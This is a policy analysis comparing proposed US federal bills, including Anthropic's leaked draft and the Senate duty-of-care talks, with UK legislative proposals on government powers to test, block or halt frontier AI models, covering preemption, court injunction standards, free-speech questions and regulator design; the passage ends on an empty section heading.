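Preemption, where federal law displaces state law, has changed the most between the versions. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft, combined reporting duties and outside audits for frontier developers with whistleblower protections, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*. In return, it would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) that this would turn the existing floor under state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft's safety rules the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged the draft harmful on balance because its preemption was so sweeping.

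The July bill narrowed the preemption to three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. States could still legislate on matters such as child safety, consumer protection and their own use of AI. The change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates.

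The July version is narrower but has no end date. Its sponsors aimed it at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all rely mainly on rules about the three subjects it would take over. In exchange, state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the reporting and verification rules. Only the US Attorney General could enforce an emergency order.

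States and developers could dispute the scope of the preemption clause in court. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations on developers, but California could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, is not new. A state ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk might also survive, because it does not concern disclosure, audits or incident reports. A state licensing scheme would be less likely to survive, because the bill expressly covers any requirement to get outside approval before release. Even where the clause did not apply, a developer could argue that a state rule was preempted because it obstructed the federal scheme.

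By November the sponsors of both House proposals had stopped seeking a federal limit on how strict state rules could be. Trahan's revision would set a federal minimum and let states go further. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks on developers' work, with civil penalties. The bill would also include "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would let her state set its own safeguards.

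A federal floor would require developers to follow the strictest state's rules as well as the federal ones. If California passed AB 1, a state office and the Commerce Secretary could each suspend the same model, and the developer could not resume until both lifted their suspensions. A floor would also give some protection against a passive Secretary, because a state could act when the federal government would not.

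The three members released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. That week Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the two with Trahan's revised bill and found that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. They considered Trahan's the least prescriptive.

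## Leaving the decision to a judge: Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model first and defend the decision in court later. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would require the government to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model. Three senators have discussed letting the government block models, after which companies could challenge the block in court. Anthropic's draft, which leaked in October 2026, has no legal status unless a member of Congress introduces it. The senators had published no text when their talks stalled in September.

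### Anthropic's draft

Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the text on Capitol Hill. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said a few congressional offices had received the draft but did not name them. The draft puts a framework that Anthropic released in June into legal language. The Next Web covered the framework at the time in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

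Only the Commerce Department could ask for a block, and only a judge of the federal district court in Washington could order one, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. If that list is complete, a model that taught people to make nerve gas would not qualify, although it could under the FRONTIER Act.

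In the court process that Hashim (2026) describes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim mentions no limit on how long a block could last. By default, a federal injunction stays in force until the court changes or ends it, and a developer that had repaired its model could ask the court to do so.

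The evaluators would be private firms that register with the Commerce Department. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that this period would start when the assessment ended, possibly well after they first saw the danger. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's assessors, the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

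The draft would bar every other federal department and official from suspending a model. Hashim reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

Cimino replied that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. That exception could be large. On 12 June 2026, export restrictions halted access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. A future administration could avoid the judge by using export controls this way again, unless the draft takes away that power.

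### The Senate talks

The other proposal comes from Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes its terms, based on interviews with aides and a lobbyist. The bill would place a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models, who would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

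A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The senators considered letting the Commerce Secretary ask a developer for proof that it was taking them, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The duty would apply all the time, so the government could question a careless company long before any danger was imminent. Judges are also used to deciding whether precautions are reasonable, though that standard would be as hard to apply to frontier models as it was under California's SB 1047.

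*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons.

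Cruz had already cancelled one committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, adding that the committee could not take it up until the session after the November elections. The same day, according to Roll Call, he told the Senate that he was still working on it with Thune and Klobuchar.

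Cruz said he wanted "independent judges" when he blocked Senator Warner's 45-day bill. That could mean either that a judge approves each block in advance, as in Anthropic's draft, or that a judge hears the company's challenge afterwards.

### Who waits while the court decides

A court may need weeks to hear experts and write a decision. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could release the model during those weeks unless the judge issued a temporary order. Under the terms Rozen reported, the model would probably stay off the market until the developer won or the judge suspended the block.

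| | Anthropic's draft | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to go to court? | The Commerce Department | The company |
| What if the government does nothing? | The developer can release the model. | The developer can release the model, unless the final bill requires testing first. |
| What happens while the court is deciding? | The developer can release the model unless the judge issues a temporary order. | The model stays blocked unless the judge suspends the block. |

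The better order depends on which mistake would be easier to correct. If a court wrongly keeps a safe model off the market for a month, the developer loses sales and users lose a month of benefits. If a dangerous closed model goes on sale before the court rules, the developer can still switch it off, though it may already have done some harm. No one can recall published weights, so the argument for blocking first is strongest for open-weight models.

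Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the government must be able to take down any frontier model first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with AI could be permanent. He cites Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example of officials already doing this in practice, and thinks a formal power followed by a quick court challenge would be better than improvised action.

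Cimino defended the court's role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but accepted that the bar cannot be so high that nobody uses the power. Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse. Besides the export restrictions, it was fighting the Pentagon in court in June over a decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk. A block could also ruin a launch even if a judge later found it unlawful.

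Under the draft, a judge could not consider a model, however dangerous, until the Commerce Department applied, so requiring a court order does not help when officials fail to act. Cimino compared the draft with the imminent-danger provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which partly address this problem. The Labor Secretary can ask a court to stop an imminent danger at work, and if the Secretary arbitrarily fails to do so, an employee at risk can sue to compel action. An AI law could give a similar right to a developer's staff or to a state attorney general.

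### The test for an injunction

A preliminary injunction is a court order that lasts while a case is pending. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over the effect of naval sonar on whales, the Supreme Court set out what the party asking for one must show:

- it will probably win the case
- it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardships favours it
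- the order is in the public interest

The second requirement could be hard for a regulator to meet, because the Court held in *Winter* that a mere possibility of irreparable harm isn't enough. Suppose testers estimate a one-in-ten chance that a model would contribute to an attack killing 5,000 people. The expected loss is 500 lives, yet a judge could find that the attack itself was unlikely and refuse the order. The government would answer that Anthropic's draft refers to an imminent "risk", so exposing the public to a one-in-ten chance of disaster is itself the harm Congress wanted to prevent. That reading is reasonable, but a careful drafter would state it in the text.

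Congress can replace the usual test for government agencies, but only if it does so clearly. The Supreme Court held this in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), when it refused the federal labour board an easier standard for court orders protecting workers during a dispute. A bill that merely let the Commerce Department "petition" a court would therefore probably still require it to meet the usual test in full. California's courts, following *IT Corp.*, are more generous to public bodies.

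Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", objected that it tells the judge to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on the market. Anthropic could reply that no judge would forget that harm, because the department would already have proved a risk of mass death or enormous damage. The ordinary test also covers the public interest on both sides. But the developer's lawyers would certainly point to the harms that Congress had listed, and it would take only one sentence to add the harm from leaving the model on the market.

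Under the general rules of federal courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and without warning the other side if waiting to hear from them would cause immediate, irreparable harm. An order without notice lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14. Such an order could prevent a developer from reacting to news of the case by publishing a model's weights. Under the workplace safety law, a restraining order without notice lasts at most five days. Mowshowitz regards that law as a thinly disguised way to take something down first and argue later, which makes it an odd precedent for Anthropic to choose if it wants the argument to come first.

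Cimino also mentioned urgent chemical risks. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency ask a court to act against an "imminently hazardous" chemical, and treats a risk as imminent if it will probably cause injury before the agency can finish an ordinary rule. This definition is practical because the emergency power is available whenever the normal procedure would be too slow. Anthropic's draft has no normal procedure on which to base a similar definition. According to Hashim, the draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model.

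### A waiting period followed by a court case

American merger law shows how a legislature can leave the final decision to a judge while preventing a company from acting before the judge has heard the case. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and normally wait 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the companies can complete the merger. If an agency asks for more information, the companies must usually wait until 30 days after both have supplied it. After that, the agency needs a court order to stop the merger.

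The FTC also faces an easier test than the one in *Winter*. Under its statute, judges weigh the equities and consider the agency's likelihood of ultimate success, and courts have not required it to prove irreparable harm separately. Congress made the test lenient because a court can hardly separate two companies once they have combined their factories and staff and shared their secrets. Publishing a model's weights is similar, because nobody can recall them afterward.

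An AI law on this pattern would require a developer to give the government access to a new model and wait, say, 30 days before releasing it. The Commerce Department would have to go to court before the period ended or let the release go ahead. The government would get time and evidence, and only a judge could extend the delay against the developer's will. Since Senator Warner's bills already include a waiting period and Anthropic's draft leaves the decision to a judge, the two sides might compromise more easily than their arguments suggest.

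The law would also need to specify what happens during an appeal. In 2000 a trial judge refused the FTC's request to block a merger between the baby-food makers Heinz and Beech-Nut. The appeal court paused the merger while it considered the case, and in April 2001 it ruled for the FTC. Without a similar pause, a developer that won in the trial court could publish its model's weights immediately.

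Merger review is an imperfect model for AI because merger judges can draw on more than a century of antitrust decisions and on economists who broadly agree on methods, whereas the science of testing frontier models is young. Companies also merge rarely, but AI developers release new versions every few months, so a full investigation of each version would delay the industry almost continuously. Antitrust agencies avoid that problem by requesting more information about only a small share of deals, and an AI regulator would have to be just as selective.

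### Whether a block would restrain speech

A company might argue that blocking a model is a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens. American courts are more hostile to these orders than to almost any other limit on speech. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court let them publish because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order.

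The government's best precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. He reasoned that delaying the article by mistake was less serious than mistakenly allowing it, which might contribute to nuclear war. About six months later the government dropped the case because others had published similar information. An order blocking the release of an open-weight model could end the same way if a foreign developer released an equivalent.

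Courts have not settled whether a model is speech. The appeal judges in *Bernstein* treated encryption source code as protected speech, but programmers write and read source code, whereas nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can read them for their meaning. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeal court accepted that a program for copying DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did. A judge could treat an order against releasing dangerous weights in the same way. Blocking a closed model raises a different question, because the public receives only the model's answers, not its weights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

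If models count as speech, a law that makes the government go to court before blocking a release has a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. Anthropic's draft would meet at least one of the conditions in *Freedman v. Maryland*, because the government would carry the burden of proof. But going to court isn't sufficient. The government did so in the Pentagon Papers case and lost because its evidence was too weak.

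### A test written by the company it would bind

Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, warns that proposals from a regulated company tend to "set the bar where the proposer can clear it". Anthropic responds that it copied the thresholds from California law, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, also noted. The numbers are the same, but California's SB 53 uses them to determine which dangers a developer has to assess and write about, while the draft uses them to determine when the government may intervene. A figure that is low enough for a disclosure rule may be too high for intervention. An AI agent's hack of another company, like the one on Hugging Face, could be alarming without coming near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

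Neely gives the company some credit because a test that a court can enforce is far more useful than voluntary principles. Companies also help to draft many laws, and lawmakers are free to change the text. Hashim calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act but considers its provisions on developers' security, containment failures and automated AI research improvements on that bill. He worries more that a weak federal law could displace stronger state laws and then be hard to replace.

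After several days of criticism, Cimino said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised a revision. He wanted to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds and invited more discussion of the burden of proof, but did not commit the company to changing either.

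### Whether judges know enough

Federal judges are generalists, and few could assess for themselves whether a test of a model's biological knowledge was sound. The phrase "without deference" makes this a bigger problem, because the judge could not simply accept the department's view on a close technical point. In *Winter* the Supreme Court gave considerable weight to naval officers' judgment about training, but Anthropic's draft would not let judges give similar weight to officials' judgment about AI.

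However, judges rule on patents, medicines and complicated mergers. They can appoint their own experts, and each side has an incentive to expose weak evidence from the other. An official reading a company's safety report alone may miss those weaknesses. Sending every case to one court would also let its judges gain experience, though a power reserved for imminent catastrophes might produce too few cases for that.

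The quality of the evidence may matter more than the judge's training. Mowshowitz expects that an evaluator chosen by the developer would often be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If the evaluator missed a danger, the Commerce Department might have nothing to bring to court, and even an expert judge would have to refuse the order. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the department its own testers and access to models before release, as Klobuchar and Cantwell wanted, and could tell judges to give some weight to the results while deciding the case for themselves.

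## The United Kingdom: ministerial powers or a separate regulator

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide whether to stop a model. The dispute in Britain is mainly about whether a minister or a specialist regulator should have that power. The government has proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. Two parliamentary committees have called for wider powers over AI, and one of them wants a single regulator to enforce a new AI law.

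The cybersecurity bill was still before Parliament on 28 November 2026, and the committees' recommendations have no legal force. Britain therefore had no law at the start of December written to let an official hold back the release of a frontier model.

### Labour's abandoned testing law

Keir Starmer's Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim that month in vaguer terms. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. He also planned to turn the AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute and part of his department, into a separate public body.

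Ministers delayed the bill several times, reportedly to align with the Trump administration, and Starmer left office without introducing it. Kyle never published the bill's text, so it is unclear whether it would have let anyone block the release of a model that did badly in testing. Andy Burnham's government, which took over in 2026, has not revived the plan.

### The October amendment

Burnham's ministers turned instead to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Starmer's government had introduced in November 2025. The bill updates 2018 rules on the computer systems behind essential services such as energy, water, transport and health, and extends them to data centres and companies that run other firms' IT. On 19 October 2026, while the bill was in the House of Lords, the government tabled a new clause on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against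 AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again.

Smith (2026) criticises the clause in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saying it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their own models, and impose sanctions on companies that refused. These powers would combine access to information with compelled testing.

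The bill would cover a developer because of who uses its model. It has a category of "critical suppliers", companies whose failure could disrupt an essential service. Smith expects that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one, both the model and its developer could fall into this category.

That trigger suits a cybersecurity law, since a fault in a model that helps to run the electricity grid could cut off power to millions of people. But it is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen would be just as dangerous if no essential service used it. The trigger also tends to come late, because essential services normally start using a model after its release. Most leading developers probably already have a customer in one of these sectors, so the use of an earlier model might give officials power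 over an unreleased one, but only if the rules let them inspect the whole company and not just the product in use.

The bill may also fail to cover developers of open-weight models. As introduced, it let regulators designate a company as a critical supplier only if it supplied directly to an essential service or a regulated IT provider. A water company can download a model's weights from a public website without dealing with the developer, who could then argue that it is not a supplier. Unless the new clause changes that test, the law might cover an American company that sells access to a closed model but not a Chinese laboratory that publishes its model's weights.

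Telecompaper reports that a consultation with industry and secondary legislation, which is rules that ministers make under an Act, will follow. Parliament can approve or reject such rules but can almost never amend them. The clause would therefore have little effect when the bill became law, and its later effect on developers would depend on regulations that ministers had yet to write. Critics called Canada's AIDA a shell for the same reason.

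The size of the sanctions may also depend on those regulations. The bill as introduced allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches of its ordinary duties. If ministers applied the same scale to AI developers, the maximum percentage would be slightly above the EU's 3%.

None of the powers that Smith lists would let a minister stop a release. A developer could be sanctioned for refusing to run a test, but one that ran the test and got an alarming result could still release the model. The government had considered going further. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

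Smith objects as much to the procedure as to the content. The government introduced the clause at the last stage when the Lords could make substantial changes, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. Her complaint is serious because the clause leaves so much to ministers, and Parliament will have even less control over the regulations than over the bill. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). A bill becomes law only when both Houses agree on the same text and the King gives his assent.

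### Orders to remove a supplier or shut down a data centre

Two other amendments to the same bill come closer to a power to stop a model. Both would give the power to a minister.

On 24 August the government published a proposal that would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors, on national security grounds, to stop buying from a technology supplier, restrict their use of its products, or disable and remove those already installed. Ministers adapted these powers from the ones they had used to restrict Huawei's equipment in Britain's 5G networks (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Liz Lloyd, the cybersecurity minister, said they would let the government act "before a threat materialises, not just after the damage is done".

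The amendment is not specific to AI, but an AI developer can be a technology supplier. A minister who distrusted a model could order data centres, hospitals and power stations to stop using it. This would not be a recall, because the public could still use the model. The order would work even for open-weight models that had already been published, because it binds the user rather than the developer, and a hospital can delete its own copy. It would not stop criminals from using their copies.

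The amendment gives suppliers little protection. According to Martin, ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order, and they could forbid the company that received the order from discussing it. In principle a supplier could ask a court to review the decision, but only if it knew about it. The FRONTIER Act also keeps provisional orders from the public, but developers receive the order and can demand a hearing.

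The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the other amendment at the bill's report stage in the Commons. The text, which the campaign group ControlAI has published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that a data centre used or deployed. The minister could use these powers only in "an AI security or operational emergency".

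Officials could enforce an order to close a data centre more easily than an order against a foreign software company, because a data centre is a building with a known address and a large electricity supply. They could also use it against any model running there, whoever had built it and whether or not its weights were public. But the order would mostly affect computers in Britain. Closing a data centre in Slough would not stop a dangerous model running on servers in Texas, and it might also shut down the computer systems of hospitals, shops and banks that rented space there. The power would be most useful against a model that had copied itself onto British servers.

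Sobel has separately put forward a bill on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bills and amendments from MPs outside the government rarely become law unless ministers support them.

### The ten gaps that MPs found

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of eleven MPs from three parties, started with the dangers of frontier models rather than the security of essential services, and asked what British law lacked.

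The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October, six days before the government tabled its clause. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns, and the committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the chair, Liam Byrne, said Parliament could not allow companies "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". The committee also promised to assess the cybersecurity bill's new protections against what it heard.

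Its report, published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps and makes recommendations on each. Three of the gaps are the lack of defined limits on acceptable harm, weak rules on liability and compensation, and poor protection for whistleblowers. The other seven concern what a regulator can find out or stop. The October clause, as Smith describes it, would fill only some of them.

| Gap found by the committee | What the October clause would add |
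|---|---|
| No legal power to get access to models | Inspection and testing, if the developer comes within the bill |
| No independent check on safety claims | Official tests, though ministers could also leave the testing to the developer |
| Too few controls on training, internal use and containment | Possibly inspection, but no stated duty to contain a model |
| No safety evidence before release | Compulsory tests, probably after an essential service has started using a model |
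| No compulsory incident reports | A stated aim of learning from incidents, with the details left for later |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Nothing |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nothing |

Irreversible release mainly means publishing a model's weights. The committee warns that cheap open-weight models from China could become widely embedded in the economy. A developer in China could ignore a British ban on publication, so a ban would work best against companies with staff or assets in Britain. For models published elsewhere, Britain would have to rely on other measures, such as the August amendment's orders to users or laws against misuse.

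The committee concluded that no single approach would be enough. It wants specific rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for harmful misuse of models, and an international convention. A general duty to prevent harm would resemble the "duty of care" that US senators have discussed. It could apply during training, whereas the October clause depends on who uses the finished product. But courts would find the duty as hard to apply as the standard in SB 1047.

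### Testers, a regulator and a minister

One argument for giving AISI these powers is that it already tests most of the leading models. Another is that a new regulator would have to compete with it for the same small group of specialists. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to protect the voluntary cooperation from companies and the ability to recruit that AISI's work has relied on.

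AISI could lose some of companies' cooperation and some of its researchers if it began to issue orders. A company will show more to testers who can only advise than to officials who might use the results to block its product, and its lawyers would want to approve every document it shared. Some researchers who joined AISI to study models might not stay to prepare court cases. AISI might also find it harder to admit that it had missed a danger if it had formally approved the model.

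Britain separates investigation from enforcement in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash and makes recommendations, while the Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can ground them. Investigators do not assign blame, so crews have less reason to hide mistakes. The law also lets investigators demand evidence, so they don't depend on goodwill. Parliament could give AISI a similar right of access to models and leave the decision about release to somebody else. That would end the dependence on consent that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe.

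A regulator separate from AISI would add little except delay if it relied entirely on AISI's findings, and it would waste scarce skills if it repeated the tests. It would need enough specialists of its own to understand the results and defend its decision in court, and the European Commission has struggled to find that many.

On the minister's role, the committee holds that decisions about which risks society should accept, and which safeguards those risks require, "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Scientists can estimate the chance that a model will contribute to an epidemic, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should accept in return for better medicines.

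This principle leaves open who should decide about a particular model. A minister could make each decision, as in Canada's AIDA, or could set the acceptable level of risk in regulations and leave a regulator to apply it. Similarly, the Treasury sets an inflation target, and the Bank of England sets interest rates without instructions from ministers. That division depends on a target that outsiders can check, as they can with published inflation figures. Nobody can yet measure a model's catastrophic risk nearly as well, so a regulator would have far more room to interpret its instructions than the Bank has.

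### The human rights committee and Lord Holmes's bill

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had gone further on the question of a regulator but said less about frontier models. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a new AI Bill. Sobel, who chairs the committee and also campaigns on superintelligence, said a single AI regulator should "set policy, monitor performance" and have the power to enforce the rules.

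A regulator that sets policy would have more independence than one that applies a minister's policy. It would also decide questions that the business committee wants to keep for the government. Sobel's own amendment to the cybersecurity bill gives the last-resort power to a minister, but this is compatible with having a separate regulator. An emergency may call for someone who can act within the hour and answer to Parliament afterwards, while routine supervision benefits from staff who stay when the government changes.

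The full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mainly about discrimination, privacy and access to remedies for people harmed by automated decisions. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, its 20 recommendations include a ban on AI that infers people's emotions and a duty of due diligence on developers as well as on the organisations that use their systems. A duty on developers would apply early enough to affect a frontier model before its release. The report also identifies limited testing by regulators before systems reach the market as one of the problems with existing protections.

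A single regulator would give companies and the public one place to go, whereas responsibility is now split between separate bodies for data protection, communications, medicines and other fields. Its remit would also be very wide. It would receive complaints about recruitment software and benefit decisions every day, but might have to deal with a frontier model capable of mass harm only once in several years. Unless the law set aside staff for such models, the daily work would probably occupy most of the regulator's employees.

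Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed a lighter kind of regulator. He introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords in November 2023. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed later that month when Parliament closed for the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, but it lapsed again when the session ended in 2026, because private members' bills cannot carry over between sessions.

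The bill would have created an AI Authority, mostly to coordinate Britain's existing regulators. The Authority would have looked for gaps in their responsibilities, monitored risks across the economy and accredited independent auditors. Companies that developed or used AI would have had to appoint an officer responsible for its safe and unbiased use, and to let those auditors examine their systems. Ministers could have added offences and fines by regulation. The bill would not have let the Authority delay a release or withdraw a model.

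The Authority would also have had limited independence. The Secretary of State would have set it up by regulations, and could have changed its functions or dissolved it after consulting whomever they thought appropriate. Parliament would have had to approve those regulations, which is some protection, but the Authority would still have had reason to avoid a serious dispute with a minister who could abolish it without a new Act.

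| Proposal | Who would hold the main power | Could it stop a frontier model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's October clause | Ministers | No, by Smith's description | Amendment to a bill before Parliament in late November 2026 |
| Government's August amendment | A senior minister | Only its use in critical sectors | Amendment to the same bill |
| Sobel's amendment | Secretary of State | Yes, in an emergency, in data centres | Proposed at the Commons report stage |
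| Business committee | Government sets acceptable risk | Yes, if Parliament fills the gap | Recommendation, November 2026 |
| Human rights committee | A single AI regulator | Depends on the enforcement powers in a future bill | Recommendation, September 2026 |
| Holmes's bill | A coordinating AI Authority | No | 2025 version lapsed in 2026 |

By convention the government replies to a committee's report within two months. An answer to the business committee is therefore due in January 2027.

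### Reynolds's case against a national law

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no single country could pass such a law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports his argument that much of the race to build AI is between the United States and China, and that developers might keep their best models out of Britain if it imposed a legal duty. Britain would then have rules but no one to regulate, which he considered as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

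Officials also fear that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models, Constantin notes, citing the Guardian. This is separate from the danger that a developer might withhold its products from Britain, which would deprive hospitals and businesses of a useful tool. Customers would notice nothing if AISI lost early access, but the government would learn about new hacking abilities at the same time as everyone else. The people who defend British networks want early notice of results such as AISI's recent finding that two OpenAI tools had completed its hardest hacking test in five hours.

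Ministers sounded less cautious a few weeks before Reynolds spoke, when the government asked Parliament for power to inspect foreign AI companies and make them test their models. The two positions are consistent if ministers regard the October clause as a reserve power for critical sectors and not as a condition of every release. That distinction may not reassure developers, because the limits of the reserve power will depend on regulations that do not yet exist.

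Some senior figures want early testing but have not settled who should require it. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said in the same week that testing before release should become the norm. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that countries must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants international action, and has asked for evidence on how to secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. Nobody in this argument thinks British law alone would be enough, but they disagree about whether Britain should wait for other countries.

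Byrne replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain. The EU and China already do this, so Reynolds was wrong if he meant that nobody can. But Britain has less to bargain with than either, because the EU has more than six times its population and China has its own frontier developers. Britain would still have a developer to regulate, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American.

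Reynolds's argument is also weaker because a legal duty to submit models for testing would add little work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already give AISI models to test before release, so a company that refused to comply would be giving up British revenue to avoid something it was already doing. Its objection would instead be to the consequences of failing a test, or to the example that Britain might set for larger markets.

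A conflict with Washington would be much harder to manage. When the White House asked developers in September to keep new models from AISI, Anthropic declined to submit one for the second time in a month, as Kelly reported. If British law had forbidden the release of any frontier model that AISI had not tested, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to defy their own government or keep their new models out of Britain until the request lapsed. A minister could have avoided this by granting an exemption, but then anyone in Washington who wanted to get round the British test would have known to lobby the minister.

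The same episode also counts against relying on goodwill. Britain had no testing law in September, and AISI lost its access anyway.

### Evidence from delayed releases

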